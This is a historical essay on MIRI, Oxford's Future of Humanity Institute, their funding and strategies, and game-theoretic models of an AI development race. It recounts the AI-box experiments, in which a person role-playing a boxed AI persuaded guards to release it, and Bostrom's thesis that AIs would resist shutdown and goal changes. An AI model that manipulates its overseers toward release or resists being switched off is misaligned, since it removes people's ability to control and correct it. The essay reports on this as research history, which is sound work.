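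Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, but Yudkowsky and Ruby, in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, put the last step in 2003, and he admits he is unsure of the order of events. Other records can make the change look earlier or later than it was. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the institute's mission for 2000 to 2006, taken from its tax returns, as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute could not have filed a return for 2000 until 2001, when Yudkowsky was already writing about Friendliness, so this wording does not show that safety was part of the plan from the beginning. The change looks later in a blog post, *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), which still quoted a description of the institute as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". His own essays best fit a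 gradual change. Safety was a side issue in 2000 and a research subject in 2001, and by 2003 at the latest he thought nobody should build a seed AI without it.

### A small team that would finish first

Yudkowsky still wanted to build an AI, but no longer wanted to begin before he knew how to make it safe. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) explained why a small group should try at all, sorting strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A plan that needs everyone's agreement fails as soon as one person or small group refuses. A plan that needs a majority, of voters or of countries, can work, but only after years of building a movement, and he warned that the movements recorded in history books are the few that succeeded. A "local" plan needs only enough talent and money in one place to do a particular job. He thought local plans were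 usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

His local plan assumed that the first AI to pass some threshold could improve itself so fast that no other could catch up, so its goals would decide the future. In the ten-developer example of the commons problem, no developer can be careful on behalf of the other nine, but under this assumption Yudkowsky's team could have been, because its AI would have been powerful enough to protect everyone. By the same reasoning, a careless developer who got there first would ruin everyone. The economist Robin Hanson argued against this assumption in a long debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, predicting slower and more gradual progress. If Hanson was right, the ten developers would improve side by side, and being careful would give none of them any power over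 the rest.

The plan also required rivals not to panic. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, an idea he called "coherent extrapolated volition". One purpose was to coordinate rivals without negotiations, since they would have no motive to fight over who built an AI that served everybody and not just its makers. But this worked only if outsiders believed the AI would serve them too, a difficulty Drexler's consortium had also faced.

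Yudkowsky also did not think that a developer could rely on a sealed laboratory, as the biologists at Asilomar had. In two experiments in 2002 and another in 2005, he played an AI locked in a box and tried, by typed conversation alone, to persuade a volunteer to let him out. He succeeded all three times. Games with acquaintances prove little about real systems, especially as he kept the conversations secret, but these showed that a human guard could be a weak point.

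The most obvious objection was that a team this careful would lose the race to build AGI. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised it in the 2008 comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's team was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Legg preferred to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", whoever built it. Another commenter replied that there was no point in building AGI sooner unless you knew that your plan would lead to a good outcome.

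Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much safety a team would lose by cutting corners. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival that wins the race has a 1 per cent chance of producing a safe AI. A fully careful team would have a 90 per cent chance if it won, but only a 5 per cent chance of winning. The overall chance of a good result is then 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 5.5 per cent. Now suppose the team cuts corners and raises its chance of winning to 50 per cent. If its AI would still be safe 20 per cent of the time, the overall chance nearly doubles, to 10.5 per cent, and Legg is right. If its AI would be safe only 2 per cent of the time, the overall chance falls to 1.5 per cent. Neither man could measure how quickly safety falls as care is reduced, but Yudkowsky thought the second case was much closer to the truth, because a mind that is nearly right about what people value might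 still destroy them.

### Summits, blogs and recruits

The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in early 2005 to look for money and staff. That winter Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched donations up to $100,000 and then joined its board of advisers. In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day event at Stanford University. By the time of the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), the annual Summit attracted about 1,000 people and had begun to make a profit. Speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

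The Summits made sense if hearing about the danger early would make the people who might one day build AGI more careful. There is little sign that the Summits slowed anybody down, and ambitious people also learned from the talks how valuable AGI might be. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who invested in their company. The institute's director of research from 2007, Ben Goertzel, was trying to build AGI. In 2008 the institute helped start his open-source project, OpenCog, even though Yudkowsky had by then given up both open-source development and the idea of coding before the safety problem was solved.

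Writing turned out to be a better way to recruit. In 2003 Yudkowsky told supporters that he needed bright programmers and planned to attract them with a book on rationality. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with sponsorship from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily on probability, bias, morality and AI. In February 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, a discussion site, and used those essays as its initial content. By 2011 the site had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and readers had formed local groups in London, New York, Paris and more than 20 other places.

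The Singularity Institute called these readers "a critical source of funding and talent", and many of its visiting researchers had first heard of it through LessWrong. At least four of its major donors in 2013 had found it through Yudkowsky's novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction, in which Harry is a keen experimenter. For 2011 and 2012, the institute planned to look for more researchers at mathematics olympiads and programming contests. It was still small, and an extra $500,000 a year would have let it hire two full-time researchers, run a summer school and offer prizes. In 2009 it had discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803.

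Teaching people to reason better is an odd response to a tragedy of the commons, because a developer in the ten-developer example who reasons perfectly still skips its safety work. Yudkowsky thought the example's payoffs were wrong for AI. He believed a developer would gain nothing by skipping safety work, since the AI would kill its makers along with everyone else. He wrote that he had finally understood he was "not being graded on a curve", meaning that being more careful than one's rivals is no protection if the task demands even more care. On this view, careless developers were making a mistake that argument might correct. But this works only on those who come to share his estimate of the danger. A developer who thinks the risk is 5 per cent, and that a rival would run the same risk anyway, still has an incentive to skip safety work, as in Hardin's tragedy of the commons.

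### A new name and a mathematical agenda

Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and began to make the institute more professional. A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the teaching in 2012. The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University that December, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its revised mission put research and advice first and included building an AI only "as necessary".

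Yudkowsky summed up the new approach in Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). He said civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and he did not expect it to start, "so our mission: just go do it". That meant finding people who could map the unsolved theoretical problems, then paying them to work. MIRI was now supplying a public good, as described in the first section: a safety theory that any developer could use. It no longer had to build the AI first, but it did have to finish the theory before somebody else finished the AI, and that developer had to be willing to use it.

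One of the problems was how an AI could trust its own successor. Suppose an AI replaces itself with an improved version only when it can prove that the new version will do no harm. The new version also acts on what it can prove, so the old one must show that whatever the new one proves is true. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent formal system can establish "if I can prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An AI therefore cannot give a general guarantee for a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. It could give one for a successor that reasons less powerfully, but then each generation would have to be weaker than the last.

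The institute also studied uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it can't be used to work out how confident a program should be about a digit of pi it has not yet calculated. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI described "logical induction", a method that gives sensible probabilities to unsettled mathematical statements and improves them over time. It was probably the institute's most admired result.

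Critics complained that few of the early staff had trained in machine learning, the technique of training a program on data instead of writing its rules by hand, which was already producing most of the progress in AI. Legg had similarly argued in 2008 that someone working on safety without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. Yudkowsky replied that safety was a property of the whole design, so it could not be added later as a separate part. Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, gave the institute's fuller reply in an essay that year. He asked which parts of the problem would remain unsolved even with unlimited computing power. He argued that even in that easier case, nobody knew how to state the right goal for an AI or make it accept correction, and that skill in training neural networks would not supply the missing ideas. The institute responded in part to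 the criticism by adding a second research agenda on machine learning in 2016 and more engineering-heavy work from 2017.

The reply was reasonable as a way of choosing research problems, but it assumed that the theory would be ready in time and would fit the systems people built. Companies instead trained enormous neural networks whose reasoning looks nothing like a formal proof, and the work on trusting successors has been of little use to them. By 2020 MIRI itself had judged its progress too slow. It judged the rest of the field's progress too slow as well, although many people there had the training that MIRI's own staff had lacked.

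### Results kept private

By then money was less of an obstacle. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophic risks, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and, in 2020, $7.7 million over two years. Its grants totalled more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. People who had grown rich from cryptocurrency, including Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, also gave large sums. This funding was still far short of the hundred million dollars in Yudkowsky's comparison, and Open Philanthropy was also supporting OpenAI, a much better-funded developer. The *Timeline of AI safety* records a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, eight times what the foundation gave MIRI that year.

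In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research private by default. Staff would release a result only after deciding that publication would do more good than harm. Yudkowsky had once equated openness with virtue. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he regretted not having known about an argument between Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, two Manhattan Project physicists. Szilard had wanted to withhold findings on nuclear chain reactions so that German scientists could not use them, but Fermi had been reluctant. The institute had already been holding back much of its technical work since the mid-2000s, partly for Szilard's reason.

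The policy reversed the mathematical agenda's assumption that sharing a safety method could only do good, as in the ten-developer example. A theory that explains how minds work is useful to every developer, including careless ones, and may help them build a dangerous AI sooner. MIRI now expected its rivals to take whatever made AI more powerful and ignore the rest. Secrecy also meant that outside researchers could not check or build on MIRI's private work, and donors had to take its progress on trust. Outsiders cannot tell whether the policy prevented any harm.

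In 2020 MIRI gave up hope that its existing research would succeed in time and began looking for "what scraps of hope remained". Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect disaster in 2022. The plan for a small team to build safe AI before anyone else had not succeeded, and much larger companies were now in the lead.

### The case for an international halt

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, politicians and journalists who had never taken extinction from AI seriously began to ask about it. The following spring, Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *Time* magazine. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, an encyclopaedia article, he wanted governments to be prepared to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. MIRI began shifting its effort towards policy and public communication in mid-2023, announced the change in January 2024 and set up a team to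 study how governments could control AI.

Two members of that team compared the choices. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 research questions under four possible futures:

- **Off switch and halt:** Countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere, then use them until researchers can show that it is safe to continue, which might take decades.
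- **US national project:** The American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control development everywhere else.
- **Light touch:** Private companies carry on much as they do now.
- **Threat of sabotage:** Countries hold one another back by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

They rated how much danger each would involve.

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
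|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project resembles Drexler's consortium, reduced to one country. Barnett and Scher object that the United States would have to stay ahead without provoking a war, and even then might be the first to build an AI it could not control. Supporters of the light-touch approach sometimes hope, like Drexler, that defensive technology will keep up with attackers. Buterin, a donor to the institute, is the best-known advocate of this idea. Barnett and Scher doubt it because a biological weapon seems much easier to make than to defend against. Sabotage can keep the peace only while each project's security is strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the AI but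 weak enough for rival governments to monitor the project and interfere.

Barnett and Scher favour a halt because it is the only one of the four in which nobody builds a superintelligence before knowing how to control it. A halt is also practical to enforce, at least for now, because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which governments could track much as the Acheson–Lilienthal panel wanted to track uranium. Barnett and Scher accept that this could change. They therefore want countries to build the off switch first and decide later when to use it, since even a government that doubts the danger from AI itself might want a way to stop terrorists from using AI.

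These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and the comparison makes the halt look better than it is, because its low scores assume that governments have agreed to it and are enforcing it. Barnett and Scher mention separately that a halt would be hard to achieve, but the scores leave out the danger of trying and failing. A treaty that bound law-abiding countries but missed one secret project would be much less safe than the first row suggests.

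Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Little, Brown published in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them, so they cannot choose the systems' goals, and that a superintelligence with goals nobody intended would have no reason to keep humans alive. The title rests on Ralph Merkle's assumption that one reckless developer is enough to ruin everyone, which Merkle had used to argue against a ban. Yudkowsky had once agreed with him, but now concluded that the ban had to be total and enforced by governments.

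The argument also changes what a treaty would have to do. If every government believed the book, none would want to build a superintelligence, and inspectors would only have to catch people who were foolish or fanatical. But a government has a strong reason to cheat if it thinks that it could probably control a superintelligence and that its rival is about to build one. MIRI therefore needs to persuade people as well as design inspections, which is why it expanded its communications and governance teams at the same time.

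At the start of 2026, MIRI's declared aim was to stop AI development until somebody solves alignment. In 2008, Yudkowsky had warned that political campaigns on this scale take most of a lifetime and advised people not to start one unless they were prepared for that. Barnett and Scher expect AI to surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s.

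## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

In the 1990s Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the same email list, the Extropians, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Yudkowsky left school early and later founded his own charity. Bostrom earned degrees in philosophy, physics and neuroscience, and in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Its staff hoped to make existential risk, then a disreputable subject, respectable enough for other people to study, and had no plans to build an AI themselves.

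Bostrom was writing about existential risk before the institute existed. He presented an early version of his 2002 paper on the subject at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001, and was at Yale when a journal published it. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, one of his first recruits, wrote the institute's history when it closed. Bostrom's paper came out three years before FHI was founded, although Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, lists existential risk among the concepts invented there.

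### A small part of a large gift

Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty when he learned through the philosopher Julian Savulescu that the computing entrepreneur James Martin wanted to pay for research on the future. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) reports that Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, he also sat next to Martin at a dinner and won him over, though Bostrom says there was no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest donation at the time. A small portion of it was enough to employ a few people at FHI for three years.

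Martin thought the twenty-first century would either secure civilisation's future or ruin it, so he and Bostrom had similar interests. Sandberg is still surprised that the institute ever started. Academic funders like a subject that has prestige, a track record and a department it clearly belongs to, and FHI's subject had none of these.

In its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. The European Union was willing to pay for work on human enhancement, so the institute began there. The project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008, and the Oxford team studied the ethics of improving memory, attention and intelligence. In this period Bostrom and Toby Ord devised the "reversal test". People who object to making everyone cleverer usually also object to making everyone less clever. Under the test, they have to explain why the present level is the best one. If they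 can't, they may just be attached to what they are used to.

Bostrom and Sandberg cared about enhancement, so they did not do the project purely for the money. But Sandberg admits that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in money, and that they had to hire people whom the outside academics on the appointment panels would accept. They also published a great deal, including 40 journal papers by July 2007.

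### Who paid, and for what

| Period | Source | Amount | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3m | Long-term, large-scale questions |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School | £1.2m | Effects of future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, an insurer | £0.9m | Errors shared across the insurance industry |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76m | Various |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8m | AI safety and strategy |
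| 2015 | European Research Council | €2m | Decisions under extreme uncertainty |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | Expansion across the institute |

Sandberg says that from 2005 to 2016 about 60 per cent of FHI's money came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The sums he lists for these three sources total only about £4.2 million, so the percentages seem to leave out the European money and the Future of Life Institute's grant.

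Each source of funding changed what FHI's researchers studied. The Martin School wanted its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, so FHI put more effort into advising governments. The school's second round of funding paid for a programme on future technology, where Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation. Many people cited the figure and, according to Sandberg, often misunderstood it.

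Amlin brought FHI a problem from the insurance industry. Insurers relied on the same few mathematical models of hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters, so one mistake in a model could hurt all of them at once. This was a collective action problem, because each firm had reason to use the standard model even though the industry would have been safer with a variety. In 2015, FHI's researchers produced a system for scoring this risk. Sandberg thought the work useful but "not a natural fit", and another Oxford institute later took it over.

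In 2011, an insider defending FHI on the discussion site LessWrong complained that it had to seek academic grants because it had too little unrestricted money. Private funders might then see the less relevant work those grants required and decide against donating. FHI eventually escaped this cycle when its funding rose substantially after Bostrom published a bestseller on AI in 2014. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* records that $1.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's money went to a new centre for AI strategy.

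Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant of £13.3 million was more than five times the total the Martin School had given. FHI could now choose its own subjects, and it expanded its work on biological risks, funded doctoral students and started a two-year programme for young researchers. At its peak it had about 40 staff. But the philosophy faculty still had to process every appointment. It had limited capacity to do so and later stopped hiring, which left much of the grant unspent.

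### The greenhouse

Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse. Researchers looked for an important topic that almost nobody was studying and did enough work to show that progress was possible. They then recruited able people, suggested what to study next, and moved on once the field could survive outside FHI. They spent a lot of time choosing topics because they thought the most important one might matter many times more than the second most important.

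Bostrom tried to protect his researchers from ordinary academic life. They had no compulsory teaching and few planning meetings, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual journals. But their jobs were insecure, because contracts lasted two or three years and only about 30 per cent of staff received an offer to stay longer.

Progress in research on extinction is hard to show because nobody can test the results by experiment. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg made some progress by examining fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the chance was tiny, but their calculation might contain a mistake. Suppose it gives a chance of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations is badly wrong, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times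 higher than the calculated figure. The three researchers argued that people who assess safety should also consider how likely their own reasoning is to be wrong. They did not conclude that accelerators were dangerous.

In 2008 FHI tried to turn such scattered work into a field. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's book *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered asteroids, nuclear war, totalitarianism, nanotechnology and AI, among other dangers. A conference the same year brought together people who had mostly studied these dangers separately, so that they could compare shared problems, such as how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Yudkowsky spoke there, and AI was only one of several topics. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in building an academic community. In 2012 FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to start a similar centre at Cambridge.

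FHI held a workshop in 2007 on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software, and published a technical roadmap the next year. The field stayed small, but FHI and the Foresight Institute held another workshop on it in 2023. Work on enhancement wound down from about 2010, partly because the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and partly because AI and extinction seemed more urgent.

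Carla Cremer, a former FHI researcher, objects to treating AI, disease and climate change as separate risks. She told Ough that researchers should study the people, institutions and pressures that create danger in all three. Ough gives the example of factory farms, whose owners keep the profits while everyone shares the risk of a new disease, much as Hardin's herdsmen share the damage to the pasture. FHI usually replied that such research was worthwhile but unlikely to produce quick results, especially at a small institute. However, its later work on competition between AI developers moved some way towards what Cremer wanted.

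### Changing the order of inventions

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom's first answer to technological competition was differential technological development, the policy of developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Like the critics of Bill Joy's call to stop, Bostrom thought that a ban on anything with large commercial potential would probably fail. A ban that some people broke might be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a machine that copies itself.

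But people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and therefore which comes first. In biology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

If a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defence against it in fifteen, everyone will be exposed for five years. If governments and donors can delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, they will shorten that period to one year without having to stop the weapon permanently.

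Delaying a weapon usually requires restraint from everyone able to build it, whereas a single donor can pay for a defence. Bostrom recognised this and argued that, in an extreme case, a coalition might have to use force against a country that refused to regulate a technology that could kill everyone.

Deciding which technologies are protective is also hard. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to speed up, because it could help people build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had also wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology.

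The case for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on how much rushing would increase its risk. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe whenever it comes, and nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk if it comes first but only 5 per cent if superintelligence already exists to help. With nanotechnology first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. With superintelligence first, it is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent. But if rushing doubles the risk from superintelligence to 40 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 per cent, which is worse than letting nanotechnology come first.

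Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" argued that anyone who wants to maximise future happiness should accept a very long delay in settling space for a small gain in safety. A civilisation that spread through space could support immense numbers of people, so every year of delay seems to waste an enormous amount of possible happiness. But the resources in space will last a very long time. If they last a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 per cent of them, which is about as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of extinction at the start. The argument would not persuade a company that expects to lose its market in two years, or a person who hopes that AI will cure a parent's illness.

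### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom began a general book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole book. FHI circulated an early manuscript in January 2011 at its first conference devoted to AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind spoke. The institute hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Eric Drexler, whose proposed nanotechnology had worried Bostrom in 2002, also joined in 2011.

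*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl to help them before they have worked out how to tame one. Bostrom then argues that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. This is known as the orthogonality thesis. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to avoid being switched off, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could therefore harm people without hating them, because it could use the matter they are made of to make more paperclips.

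Bostrom also gave a simple formula for how fast such a machine might improve, dividing the effort going into improvement, which he called optimisation power, by the difficulty of further progress, which he called recalcitrance. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the AI does most of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. If the difficulty stays the same, progress becomes exponential, but if it rises as fast as the effort, progress remains steady. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had debated much the same question in 2008. Bostrom thought a fast take-off was likely enough to prepare for, and that it might give the leading project a lasting advantage over everyone else.

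Such a prize would give each project a strong reason to neglect safety, a danger FHI researchers had already begun to model mathematically. Bostrom applied his 2002 principle within AI, wanting research on controlling it to advance faster than research on making it powerful. He also wanted developers to agree early that superintelligence should benefit everyone. A company might, for example, promise to share any profits above an extremely high level.

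FHI researchers later developed this idea into a detailed proposal called the "windfall clause", in which AI companies would promise in advance to share any extremely large profits. A company gives up little by signing early, while it still thinks such profits are unlikely. If its rivals sign too, winning the race to build advanced AI matters less to each of them, so they have less reason to cut corners. But a company would owe the most when it had become rich and powerful enough to break its promise.

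The book was a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, said it was the best thing he had seen on the subject. The next year Bostrom spoke to a United Nations committee. Ough suggests that publicity may also have done harm, because people such as Altman might have been less alert to the power of AGI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. The Singularity Institute's summits carried the same risk. Nobody can measure how much the book increased caution or ambition.

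Some of the strongest criticism came from inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that companies could get most of the benefits of AI from many specialised services, without building a single machine that pursued its own goals. Seth Baum, who runs another institute that studies catastrophic risk, told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems rather than a single one that takes over the world, though he said that might change again. If Drexler and Baum are right, no project wins outright, and safety depends on how a number of companies behave year after year, which is much closer to Hardin's problem of the shared pasture than to a race.

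### The governance team leaves

FHI started a Governance of AI Program in 2017 under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, because safety methods only help if developers adopt them. Its researchers studied how criminals and governments might misuse AI, and how closely China's AI abilities matched what foreigners believed. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe also studied the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, looking for lessons on controlling powerful technology. In the same years Bostrom worked on two more abstract dangers: the "unilateralist's curse", where one mistaken person acts for everybody, and the "vulnerable world", where some invention ruins civilisation by default.

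The governance group became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says the team left to escape the philosophy faculty's restrictions. Although the move looked like the greenhouse method's greatest success, its timing therefore owed as much to those restrictions as to the field's maturity.

### The freeze and the closure

The faculty stopped FHI from raising money and hiring in 2020. Staff blamed a bureaucracy built for replacing philosophy lecturers every few decades. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In the first year of the Covid pandemic, Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a forecasting project to warn the world about a second wave.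 A philanthropist offered the money, but the university would have found it too difficult to accept, and the expansion never happened.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI from 2011, disagreed with this account. He wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", often over matters that had nothing to do with its intellectual freedom. When he arrived, colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh began meeting him once a month and found that FHI could do nearly everything it wanted if it followed the right procedure. He later saw the administrator work over a holiday to help a researcher's family with a visa. Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't claim that Oxford had always behaved well.

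The faculty had smaller grievances too. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how staff bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the bill. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but told him that he delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom says this set the institute back by about a year. FHI had also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more independence, which staff say was badly received.

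In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had written in 1996, because a critic had found it and was about to release it. In it he claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised and said he completely repudiated the email, though some of his colleagues thought the apology insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

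Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The closing statement, reproduced in LessWrong's *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". Bostrom says Oxford told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part. Oxford has not contradicted him, but its public statement gave no specific reason.

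Most of the evidence comes from FHI's people, because the university and the head of the faculty have declined to answer questions. Even so, Sandberg, who argues the other side, lends support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation. He concedes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and made serious mistakes in dealing with other parts of Oxford. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on similar subjects in the same faculty but in a more conventional academic style, outlived FHI, so the subject alone was probably not the problem. But lapses such as the forgotten SIM cards hardly explain a freeze that lasted for years at an institute with millions of pounds to spend. Bad habits at FHI probably started much of the trouble, and by 2020 neither side trusted the other enough to resolve it.

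Bostrom considered handing management to a chief executive, and senior staff discussed moving to a college, joining the physics faculty or leaving Oxford altogether. They hesitated to give up the university's name, which had helped them get a hearing for their ideas in parliaments and at the United Nations. Yudkowsky, who had more freedom but no university, had found those ideas much harder to promote. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

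### Where the people and projects went

BioEdge's *Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* quotes FHI's farewell message, in which its staff noted that "leading AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits" and university centres now pursue topics that had once struggled in a single philosophy department. The staff could fairly claim some of the credit for this. Ough thinks the world would have started working on AI governance without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people.

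Jan Leike, who had worked on AI safety at FHI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. He led alignment work at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to make AI safe by design. Drexler still works on AI strategy, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. By 2025 Ord and several former colleagues were at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and has no tie to the university.

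Shortly before the closure, Bostrom published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people might do with their lives if AI goes well. He told Ough that he had had enough of academia and was in no hurry to run anything again. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same philosophy faculty, with new staff.

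## Mathematical models of a race to build dangerous technology

In a race to build a superintelligence, one team could win, and everyone else would then depend on how careful that team had been. Such a race might therefore differ from Hardin's commons, where the herdsmen ruin the pasture together, each doing a little of the damage. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to calculate how careful the teams in such a race would be, using a game that needs only five quantities. FHI issued their paper, *Racing to the Precipice*, as a technical report the year before Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, but it was partly MIRI's work too. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) had already written about arms races and AI when Carl Shulman was at the Singularity Institute, and MIRI's *New Paper* credits his share of the 2013 model to his time there as a research fellow.

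### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level.

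The width μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions gains ten times the largest possible difference in skill. If μ is 10, a weak team can seldom catch up that way.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

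### When no team knows how good it is

In the simplest case the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose they have all chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε.

Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, because the winning AI works with probability *s* whoever builds it, and the team prefers its own working AI to a rival's by *e*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

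*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance is 80 per cent. With two teams and an enmity of 0.4, the formula gives 1.25, so both teams take full precautions.

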